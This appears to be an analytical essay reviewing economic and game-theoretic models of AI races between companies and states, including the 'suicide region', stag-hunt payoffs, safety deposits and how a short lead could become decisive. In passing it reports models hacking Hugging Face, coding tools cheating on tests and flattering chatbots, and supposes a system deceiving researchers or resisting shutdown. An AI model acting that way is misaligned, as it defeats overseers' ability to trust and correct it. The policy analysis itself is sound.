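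How much safety rivals give up also depends on what they learn about each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that each choose when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. Once one has stopped, the other continues only while its proportional gain in profit exceeds the added risk of disaster. For example, it would accept a 1% risk for a month of work that permanently raised its profits by 2%.

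If each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. With a long enough delay, neither may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain. Knowing a rival's actions can therefore make a race safer, even when knowing its capabilities makes the race more dangerous.

### Are close races the most dangerous?

With public information, Armstrong and colleagues find that risk is greatest when the leading teams are level. But in their model each team chooses only once, and then the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft on international races for risky technologies, models two states that learn over time. In each period a state can use the technology immediately or wait until it understands the technology better. It can also choose between a powerful version and a weaker one that it understands well enough to use more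 safely.

A closer race can be safer. Suppose the follower would hate to see the leader win and is behind, but not hopelessly. It can't expect to win by being careful, so it gambles on an AI system it doesn't understand, and the leader may take more risks in response. If the follower catches up, it can compete without gambling, and the danger falls. A follower is less likely to gamble if doing so would still leave it little chance of winning, or if it could accept the leader's victory. In those cases, catching up would make the race more dangerous.

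For AI, slowing a rival could make it either give up or become reckless. A country that has some advanced chips and fears its opponent's victory is closer to the reckless case than one with almost no chips. The model doesn't establish where China or a particular company falls between these cases, but it gives a reason to doubt that a longer lead always gives the leader more time for safety.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can sometimes raise the total risk. A safer version of a technology might lead a state to use a more powerful design that it previously thought too dangerous, just as better brakes might lead a driver to go faster. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce the total risk.

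That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already willing to use dangerous versions and so have less room to become more reckless. Even so, enmity raises the chance of disaster whenever it has any effect in the model.

### More companies dividing the same resources

In the models so far, each competitor has a given capability and chooses how to use it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask what happens when more companies split a fixed pool of resources. Each company divides its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less dangerous but delays it.

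When more companies compete, each puts a larger share of its spending into speed. The industry spends no more in total, but it reaches AGI sooner and the result is more likely to be catastrophic. An opposing argument is that dividing the world's chips could slow progress, because some methods work only at very large scale. Both effects could be real, and which is larger would depend on how much a joint project gained from its size.

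The number of companies also affects whether extra resources make AGI safer or more dangerous. Up to a critical number of companies, reaching AGI is worth more to a company than it can expect to lose in a disaster. Above that number, the expected value is negative, though companies still race for reasons discussed in the next section. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number, it can also make AGI safer because companies spend some of the resources on precautions, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous.

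In an industry with few companies, restricting chips could therefore backfire by leaving them less to spend on safety. It would still delay AGI, so a government would have to weigh the extra time against the risk that AGI would be more dangerous when it arrived. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a better policy might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

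According to UChicago Harris, the model also gives a company a reason to promise more safety on its own. If rivals believe the promise, they should slow down too, and all of them could end up better off. This contradicts Anthropic's argument that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. However, Anthropic's decision to drop an earlier promise makes a new one harder for rivals to believe.

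### Does safety always cost speed?

In all of these models, competitors give up some speed or capability to be safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explicitly makes a similar assumption. It treats racing as a willingness to sacrifice some safety for competitive advantage, and much of its case against racing depends on this. The assumption fits cases where a long test delays a release, or where a company uses chips to study an AI model's dangers instead of training the next one.

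The idea that companies trade safety for speed fits badly when the safety problem is also a fault in the product. Coding systems sometimes produce something that looks like a solution but doesn't solve the problem, and flattering chatbots tell users that bad ideas are good. A company that fixes these faults makes its AI both safer and more useful. Skipping precautions can also slow a company down. OpenAI, for example, stopped some training because of its models' hacking.

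A small change to the no-information model shows how much safety measures that don't slow teams down could help. Suppose teams can reach 40% safety without losing speed, with full enmity and µ = 1. In a race of five teams, each would have chosen 20% safety but now chooses 40%, because going lower gains it nothing, and the risk falls from 80% to 60%. In a race of two, each team chooses 50% either way, so the change makes no difference. The risk then depends on whether the teams will give up speed for safety beyond 40%.

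The precautions that help a product are also probably not the ones that matter most for superintelligence. Customers quickly notice code that doesn't work, but they can't easily tell whether a system would disobey its owner in an untested situation. A company that spends a year studying this possibility may have nothing new to sell.

### Can a loser cause the disaster?

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, as if every other team's system were harmless. But OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face although no team had won the race. A dangerous system can do damage during testing, and a team that comes second may still build one.

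Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that only the winner's safety counts by letting the loser's safety count for part of the total. In a fully decisive race between two states that don't know their own capability, with full enmity and µ = 1, the risk is 50% if only the winner's safety counts and 75% if both states' safety counts equally. With enmity at 0.5, the same change raises the risk from zero to 25%. The risk rises because each state now controls only part of the overall danger, so it benefits less from its own care.

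Shared responsibility could help in one respect. Young (2025) argues in *Who's Driving?* that shared investments in AGI safety become more valuable as more developers join, which makes it possible to design arrangements where cooperating is each developer's best choice. If one company finds a reliable way to detect deception by AI, others can use it without having to rediscover it. But the company might keep the method secret if it also made AI more capable, as Tomasik expected competing teams to do.

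### What if competitors misjudge the risk?

A team in the original model knows exactly how dangerous its choice is, because choosing *s* = 0.5 means accepting a 50% risk. Real companies can't know their risk exactly. They disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and the least worried may give up the most safety.

Mistakes about risk can greatly change how much safety teams choose. If the two teams in the earlier example with no information, full enmity and µ = 1 both think that skipping precautions is half as dangerous as it really is, they choose zero safety instead of 50%, and disaster becomes certain. Their mistake makes winning look more valuable and precautions look less useful, and both effects lead them to choose less safety.

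Uncertainty can also lead to caution. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two companies that don't know whether their AI is safe. Each can release it now, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and release it later. Releasing first gains a company a larger market share, so both may release too early.

If two competing companies use similar methods, each can learn about its own system's risks from the other's release. When private tests are poor, a company may prefer to wait and let its rival release first. But similar methods can also encourage early release, because they make it more likely that both systems are safe, in which case a company that waited would lose customers.

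Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm. That's reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but if a superintelligence resisted being switched off, people might not get a chance to learn from the first release.

### Are companies already cutting corners?

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that competitors are giving up safety for speed. He notes that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their published policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. This is direct evidence that the companies expected competition to affect safety, though it doesn't show that any of them has relaxed its safeguards.

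Brundage's first piece of evidence about how companies behave is that outside testers get less time than they used to. In the past, companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months. By 2025, their safety reports typically described external tests lasting from a few days to a few weeks. METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 took ten business days, which is within that range.

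Brundage argues that improvements in testers' work don't fully explain why tests have become shorter. If they did, companies would be fixing more of the known or easily discoverable problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and people reported that Claude Code and other coding tools were cheating on programming problems.

This is good evidence that companies release models with faults they could have found, but weaker evidence that competition made them do it. Software companies with few rivals also release faulty products. Stronger evidence would compare models released under pressure from a rival's launch with models released when no rival was close. The faults in both of Brundage's examples also harmed the product, so the companies had commercial reasons to fix them.

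Brundage's evidence on security is more troubling. He cites a RAND study which found that leading companies were years away from reliably protecting their models against sophisticated state attackers, although some expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. A company whose model was stolen would lose its lead, but much of the harm would fall on everyone else. A company that neglects security to move faster may also help the rival it is trying to beat.

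## Why race if a catastrophe would hit everyone?

A developer that cuts precautions endangers itself along with everyone else. If an uncontrolled superintelligence could destroy both the United States and China, each would seem to have a good reason to hold back, regardless of what the other did. People who favour racing reply that one country can't remove the danger by holding back, because its rival would build the same technology anyway. The country that held back would still face the risk of catastrophe, and if none happened, it would face a rival with superintelligence.

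### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owners complete military dominance over everyone without it. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), he and others therefore argue that a coalition of democracies should build superintelligence first and use the advantage to protect itself from authoritarian states.

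Aschenbrenner doesn't think parity would be a safe alternative. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, quotes his reasons for calling a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also realise that a lag of a few months could become permanent. If two rivals were nearly level, either could break the treaty with a short sprint, and each would fear that the other was about to.

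A lead also gives the leader time to work on safety. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when its researchers discover that their newest system is deceiving them. They could spend five months on the problem and still arrive first. With a two-week lead, they would have to choose between fixing the system and winning. Armstrong and colleagues' public-information model supports this point. But a lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and a follower unwilling to lose may take greater risks to catch up.

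The same essay quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but if the people who fear superintelligence are right, building one and using it are the same act. If a rival secretly builds one and keeps control of it, it is too late to respond by building another. Ash concludes that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

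### How the catastrophe drops out of the calculation

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns the fear of coming second into a mathematical model. Two states can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the race. Their choices depend on five quantities:

- *V* is the value of a safe AGI.
- *S* is the share of that value that goes to the follower.
- *I* is the leader's cost of deploying.
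- *π* is the chance that the AGI is safe, which rises with the time the states spend on safety research.
- *D* is the cost of a catastrophe to each state.

The expected payoffs are:

- **Leader:** (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- **Follower:** *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The payoffs for leading and following both contain (1 − *π*)*D*, because an unsafe AGI would hurt both states equally. This term cancels out when a state compares the two. As long as the follower's share is below half, a state prefers to lead once *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is.

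A state deciding whether AGI is worth the risk at all would compare leading with its payoff if nobody deployed, which is zero. Leading is better only if the prize *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). A planner who cared about both states would count the catastrophe twice, once for each state, and would require *V* to be at least (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

The table gives these thresholds when deploying costs 1, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and second place is worth nothing.

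| Cost of catastrophe to each state (*D*) | Prize at which a state deploys to avoid coming second | Prize that justifies the risk to the leader | Prize that justifies the risk to both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 |

Suppose the prize is worth 3 and a catastrophe means a loss of 10. Leading is then worth −0.6 on average and following is worth −2, so a state that expects its rival to deploy will try to deploy first, although both would be better off if nobody did. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens, from 1.25 to 3.75, the "suicide region".

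Raising *D* from 10 to 100 makes the region much wider. More of the deployments the states would make anyway become bad bets, but neither state deploys sooner.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that waits can expect to survive. Waiting then has a payoff of about zero, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The contrast depends partly on Tan's assumption that a nuclear rival holds back for fear of retaliation, while a rival in the AGI race deploys.

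### Can fear of a catastrophe speed up the race?

The cost of a catastrophe cancels out exactly only if both states would be equally careful. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70% chance. Its deployment threshold falls to (*I* − 0.1*D*)/0.8. At *D* = 10 the threshold is zero, so the state would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it to keep its rival from going first.

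Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and attributes this kind of reasoning to Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The incentive may give the people most worried about AI the most reason to hurry. Two rivals can both believe they are the safer one, even though at most one of them can be right.

Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to stop the race. It would raise everyone's estimate of *D*, which cancels out, and increase the saviour premium. However, an accident can also make people less confident that their own AGI is safe. If *π* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the deployment threshold rises from 1.25 to 2 even in Tan's model. This extra caution is far too little, because at *D* = 10 the prize would now have to be 12 to justify the risk. The pauses in training during 2026 may be examples of this limited caution.

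### Is waiting really worthless?

Tan openly treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way, and he leaves calculating the value of waiting to later research. This is a significant gap because economists have found races in which rivals wait together. Tan cites the economist Helen Weeds, who showed in 2002 that enough uncertainty about a technology can lead competitors to delay even when the winner would take everything.

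A rival that is certain to deploy may still wait. In Tan's model, AGI becomes safer the longer the states spend on safety research. If the rival would wait until AGI had a 90% chance of being safe, a state that deployed at 80% would double the chance of a catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe then no longer cancels out, and the state's deployment threshold rises to 2.5 at *D* = 10 and 13.75 at *D* = 100. Tan's result therefore requires a rival that would deploy about as soon, and about as dangerously, as the state.

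### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected. In a stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and to chase rabbits if the other won't.

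*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the race becomes a stag hunt once a catastrophe is likely enough. In its model, winning with a safe superintelligence is worth *W*, losing to a rival's safe superintelligence is worth −*W*, and doom is worth *D*, a negative number. If neither side builds, both get zero. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner loses control of its AI with probability *q*.

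A side that builds alone has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*)*W* − *q*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the loss from doom. This is worse than the zero payoff from mutual restraint when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + |*D*|). If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, which is where Ash's figure comes from. In the essay, the threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

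The next table shows one state's payoffs when winning is worth 1 and doom is nine times as bad.

| This state | Its rival | Payoff if the risk of doom is 5% | Payoff if the risk of doom is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Holds back | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Holds back | Builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Builds | Builds | −0.45 | −1.80 |

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the state does better by building whether or not its rival builds, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a stag hunt at a 20% risk, because the state then does better by holding back if its rival also holds back.

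The essay and Tan agree that building is the state's better choice when the rival is certain to build. In the bottom two rows, building improves the state's payoff by 0.95 at the lower risk and 0.80 at the higher one. The size of the loss from doom doesn't affect this gain, because the state faces the same risk of doom whether or not it builds.

They differ when the rival might wait, because a state that builds alone creates a danger that nobody would otherwise face. Tan's payoff formulas can then produce a stag hunt too. In the earlier example, with a prize worth 3 and a catastrophe worth −10, a state gets −0.6 if it deploys alone and zero if neither deploys, so it prefers to wait if its rival also waits.

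### How much trust does restraint need?

A state rarely knows what its rival will do. With the essay's payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the rival's chance of holding back is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*/(*q*|*D*|). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, then at a 20% risk of doom, holding back makes sense for a side only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. At an 11% risk, it must be about 90% sure. At the essay's threshold of 10%, an agreement becomes possible only between rivals who trust each other completely, so real rivals would need the risk to be higher.

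The essay is right that making defeat worse never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But a worse defeat does raise the amount of trust that restraint requires, so Ash's worry about defeat still matters. At a 20% risk of doom, if losing is three times as bad as winning is good, each side must be 62% sure that the other will hold back, up from 44%.

Katzke and Futerman call the same kind of game a "trust dilemma". In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They conclude that inspectors wouldn't need to catch every violation for an agreement to work. But they chose the payoffs to illustrate the game, so the 11% isn't an estimate of how much trust the United States and China would need.

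They also describe a case in which racing would be rational. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if America doesn't. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It would then build one, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance. An agreement would change its mind only if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

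### Would winning be safe for the winner?

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China should both value restraint highly, because the winner of a race would be in danger too. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and ask what else would follow.

A project that could soon disable other countries' nuclear forces would look like a threat to their survival. China or Russia might attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded, hoping to keep the war limited. They would have less reason to attack if they thought they could win the race themselves, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time for safety. Secrecy is unlikely to solve this problem, because such a large project would be hard to hide. The leader would also lose its lead if spies stole its models.

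Aschenbrenner's plan faces a serious difficulty because it needs a lead that is large enough to leave time for safety work but doesn't frighten a nuclear-armed rival into attacking.

The leader would probably have to improve its AI extremely quickly to overpower every other military and AI system. That would leave researchers little time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and methods that worked on one version might fail on the next.

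Even if the leading country kept control of its superintelligence, the few people in charge of it would have an enormous advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign countries. They could use that advantage to carry out a coup, even in a democracy. A race would also encourage the government to work in secret, which would make these people harder to hold to account.

These are good reasons for citizens to prefer restraint, but weaker ones for a leader who expects to be one of the few people in charge. Katzke and Futerman assume that states act mainly to survive, so their argument applies less well to governments that want to dominate others or officials who want power for themselves.

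### What if the choice is only between fast and careful?

Governments seldom face a choice between building superintelligence and never building it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. In the model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first to develop it gets *A*, and the other gets *B*, which is smaller but still positive. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x*, below 50%, of arriving first. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

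The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and the slower country has a 25% chance of arriving first. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 2 before the shared cost. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate whatever each expects the other to do. If it is 3, both can keep to the baseline pace, but each will still accelerate if it expects the other to. As in Tan's model, the shared cost cancels out when the rival is already accelerating.

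Countries can revisit their choice as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn money from ordinary AI. In the example with a shared cost of 1, a country that accelerates alone comes out ahead by 1 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both countries can keep to the baseline pace as long as doing so earns each of them at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 1.

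Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI appears closer. It may be hard even earlier, because a country that accelerates alone could easily earn more from ordinary AI. Countries can threaten to accelerate permanently if a rival does, but this threat is weak when the race is nearly over.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is more pessimistic. In its basic game, the United States and China would gain the most economic growth if both cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Adding AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse and loss of control.

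Repetition can help in the model of Abraham and colleagues, but it increases instability in Root's. A long race wouldn't necessarily lead to cooperation, because it would give rivals more time to build trust but also more opportunities to harm each other.

### Could the payoffs be changed?

Tan proposes making the leader pay for taking risks. Before deploying AGI, a developer would have to pay a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The follower pays nothing, so this cost doesn't cancel out.

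If second place is worth nothing, a deposit equal to *D* makes a state deploy only when the prize justifies the risk to itself. A deposit of 2*D* makes it take account of the risk to both states. At *D* = 10, a deposit of 20 raises the deployment threshold from 1.25 to 6.25. (The formula in the first draft of the paper, Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025), gives a required deposit of zero in this case, but the draft's own equations imply *D*.)

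In Tan's equation, the leader loses its deposit only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe. If a leader that skipped certification always lost its deposit, as he proposes in the text, a deposit of 4 would have the same effect as a deposit of 20 has in the equation.

Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks the scheme would work better for severe but survivable disasters, and that smaller deposits would still help. This is plausible for companies that answer to a government, but much less so for the United States and China, because no regulator could take a deposit from either of them. A state that expected to dominate the world might also be willing to lose its deposit.

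Guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize would reduce the fear of coming second. In the same example, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets 40%. At *D* = 100, the follower would need about 49%. But the follower would have to trust the owner of a superintelligence to hand over that share.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would take money from the race's gains and spend some of it on speeding up safety research. If that research raised the chance of safe AGI from 80% to 95%, the suicide region at *D* = 10 would shrink to prizes between about 1.05 and 1.58. The states would still race, but with much safer technology.

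### What would each side have to believe?

Whether the risk of doom deters a government from racing depends on how much it values winning. Aschenbrenner is right that a government that starts to take superintelligence seriously will see a bigger prize as well as a bigger danger. A reader of the August essay added that a leader might expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age. If people value winning as much as they fear doom, they may race even when the risk of doom is 40%.

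Some of the people in charge say the risk is high. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put it at 10% or more, and Xi Jinping has mentioned the danger of losing control of AI. Amodei and Musk are still building more powerful systems, but that could happen in a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma, because people in a stag hunt who expect their rivals to build will build too.

Both sides must also estimate the risk similarly. Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and one side puts the risk at 20% while the other puts it at 5%. The less worried side gains by building even if its rival waits. Knowing this, the more worried side has to build too.

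All these calculations assume that a state doesn't add to the danger by joining a race already under way. In a reply to a reader, the essayist notes that this assumption fails if the loser's AI can also cause doom. Suppose the two AIs are equally dangerous and could fail independently. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back once the risk from each AI passes about 11%, even if its rival is certain to build. This answers Tan's argument, because a second project adds a second chance of disaster. It applies only if the loser's AI could do its damage before the winner stopped it.

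Tan's assumption that the rival won't wait fits American AI companies fairly well, because they can see each other releasing more powerful models. It fits the United States and China less well, because there is only weak evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. The American government could make all its AI companies slow down together, which no single company can do, but it would first have to judge how likely China was to hold back as well.

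Finally, a state's choice depends on how bad it would be to come second. Tan assumes that second place is worth nothing because he expects the leader to dominate every field. If the follower could keep a quarter of the prize, the threshold for deploying would double from 1.25 to 2.5.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare for AGI without trying either to win the race or to slow it down, partly by developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. If those defences worked, second place would be less frightening, and a country would have less reason to gamble on arriving first. But they would have to work against a leader whose AI might be improving very quickly.

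## When does a lead of a few months become decisive?

How bad it is to come second depends on how far ahead the winner is and how long it stays there. Shulman and Armstrong gave the best-known argument that a short lead could matter. They imagined a government that has sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years and uses it to start an intelligence explosion. Its rivals might be only months behind, but they would lag by many generations of technology until their own explosions began.

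Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead of many generations would be much more likely than a lead of one to let its owner safely disarm everyone else, even rivals with nuclear weapons. They didn't claim that any particular invention would be decisive.

Shulman and Armstrong compared a lead in AI with the race for the atomic bomb. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. These delays were long considering that Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it. They argued that if a leader in AI had a similar head start, and the intelligence explosion sped up progress enough, it could keep its monopoly with much less expense and loss of life than the United States would have faced in keeping its own after 1949.

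The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it did not gain control of the world, and it's unclear whether it could have. Readers argued about this under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One thought the United States could have taken over the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory and army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities probably wouldn't have defeated it. If the second reader is right, even a four-year lead in one revolutionary weapon may not be decisive. Shulman and Armstrong's argument depends on a lead in many technologies at once.

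### Turning months into years

Suppose an intelligence explosion makes the leader progress *k* times as fast as normal, and the follower starts its own after a lag of *L*. By the time the follower starts, the leader has made progress that would normally take *kL*.

| Lag (*L*) | Gap at *k* = 3 | Gap at *k* = 10 | Gap at *k* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 5 months | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| 4 months | 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years |
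| 7 months | 1.8 years | 5.8 years | 17.5 years |
| 4 years | 12 years | 40 years | 120 years |

The gap can't exceed the total progress made during the explosion. If progress levels off after the equivalent of two years, a leader at *k* = 10 reaches that point in less than three months, and a follower that starts four months later is two years behind rather than 3.3.

Once the follower has started, it also progresses *k* times as fast, so the gap stops growing. When the leader's progress levels off, the follower begins to close the gap and catches up after a further *L* (about four months for a follower that was four months behind), however large the gap has become.

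A follower with fewer chips would take longer. Suppose the leader makes ten years of progress in four months, and the follower starts four months later and moves at half the speed. The follower needs eight months to make the same progress, so it finishes eight months after the leader.

A lead of a few months is decisive only if, before the follower catches up, the leader can do something that the follower couldn't undo later, such as destroying the follower's project or taking control of resources that both would need.

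### How long were the lags in earlier races?

Bostrom, whose book made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term, looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. He roughly estimated how long the second country took to match the first:

- 49 months for the atomic bomb
- 36 months for the hydrogen bomb
- 4 months for launching a satellite
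- 1 month for launching a person into space
- 4 months for intercontinental missiles
- 60 months for missiles carrying several warheads with separate targets

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years between competing projects are typical. If an explosion took days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second one started. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it together and no one would get far ahead. Either could happen if the explosion took an intermediate length of time.

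Two projects can go through an intelligence explosion at overlapping times and still end up with very different capabilities, because the explosion may speed up as it goes. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes a year to get from human level to superintelligence. Most of the improvement comes from people for the first nine months and from the AI itself for the last three. A project with a six-month lead would reach superintelligence three months before its rival's AI began doing most of its own improvement.

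In a simple model from the same book, an AI's capability *I* grows at a rate of (*c* + *I*)*I*, where *c* is the work that people put into improving it. With Bostrom's numbers, capability doubles every 18 months while people do all the work. Once the AI contributes as much as they do, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability rises a thousandfold within 18 months of that point.

Now suppose a follower takes the same path, always four months behind. When the leader reaches the crossover, its AI is only 17% more capable than the follower's. When the leader has improved a thousandfold from there, the follower has improved about sixfold.

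The model's growth becomes infinite at 18 months, so it must fail before then, and it is least reliable when the gap widens most. Grace also pointed out that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar rate to the project, so the project shouldn't expect to be far ahead at that stage.

One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a sudden jump looks weaker now. He imagined a machine with a ten-year-old's understanding becoming superintelligent by reading the whole Library of Congress in a few weeks. Companies have since trained language models on enormous amounts of text, so AI has already had most of the benefit of reading the library without becoming superintelligent.

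### How fast would it go, and where would it stop?

Several estimates put *k* around ten, though they don't all measure the same thing. Chan and colleagues think a tenfold speed-up is possible after full automation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than a decade, an average speed-up of at least tenfold across science and engineering.

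Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), studied an explosion driven by better software, with no increase in chips. They gave about a 60% chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. On these estimates, *k* is likely to average above 3 but unlikely to average above 10. With a four-month lag, *k* = 3 leaves the follower only one year of progress behind.

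Progress could be much faster for a short time, and the total depends on where it levels off. To estimate that point, the researchers asked various people how much more efficient than a human brain AI might become, then had others review the answers. One of the researchers later agreed in an online discussion that the true uncertainty was far wider than the paper's model allowed. Correcting for this would raise the estimated probability of a very dramatic explosion and leave the leader and its rivals less sure when the leader's advantage would end.

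A shortage of computing power for experiments and training runs could stop progress earlier. If the follower has more chips, its explosion may even be faster. The formula simplifies by assuming that both sides move at the same *k*, which could favour either of them.

### How many years ahead is enough?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 as his example of a decisive lead. He argues that the American-led coalition defeated Iraq overwhelmingly because its technology was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead.

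Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reaches a similar figure by scaling down a longer lead. He concludes that a great power of the industrial age could have taken over the world if it had been 30 years further ahead. If AI makes history move 10 to 100 times as fast, the same advantage would require a lead of 0.3 to 3 years. A period of steady but much faster progress would be enough, without a sudden jump in capability.

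His lower figure of about four months requires *k* = 100. At *k* = 30, a country would need a lead of eight months to be 20 years ahead and a year to be 30 years ahead. At *k* = 10, it would need two to three years. If these historical comparisons are a fair guide, a four-month lead is decisive only in an explosion considerably faster than Davidson and Houlden think likely.

The comparisons may also overstate the leader's advantage, because a year of progress in AI doesn't bring an equal amount of progress in weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the greatest acceleration in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. A superintelligence might design an excellent missile defence in a week, but someone would still have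 to build and test it.

Davidson estimates that once AGI exists, the stock of factories and machines could double in about a year. At that pace, it would grow by only 26% during a four-month lead. A leader that needed a new generation of weapons in large numbers would probably still be building them when its rival caught up.

This gives the leader a reason to use methods that need little construction. It could break into its rivals' computers, corrupt their AI models or damage their data centres. Delaying the follower by a year would extend a four-month lead to sixteen months, leaving more time to build factories. Bostrom expected a leader to make its advantage permanent in roughly this way, by disabling competing projects. Attacking a rival's computers is therefore probably the most plausible way to turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, although it could start a war before the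 leader was ready.

People would have to make these decisions very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if the twentieth century had gone ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. A government with a four-month lead might spend most of it working out what its AI could do, checking whether the AI was telling the truth, and arguing about whether to use it. The government could hand the decisions to the AI, but then it would need to trust the AI completely.

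### Must the leader be stronger than everyone else combined?

Many people doubt that one project could get so far ahead of the rest of the world. As Kokotajlo presents their argument, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than everyone else combined. Growth would be continuous and spread across many projects, as it was in the Industrial Revolution. Followers would buy or steal what they lacked, and weaker powers would form coalitions against the strongest. In a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson similarly argued that AI would advance through many improvements shared across the economy.

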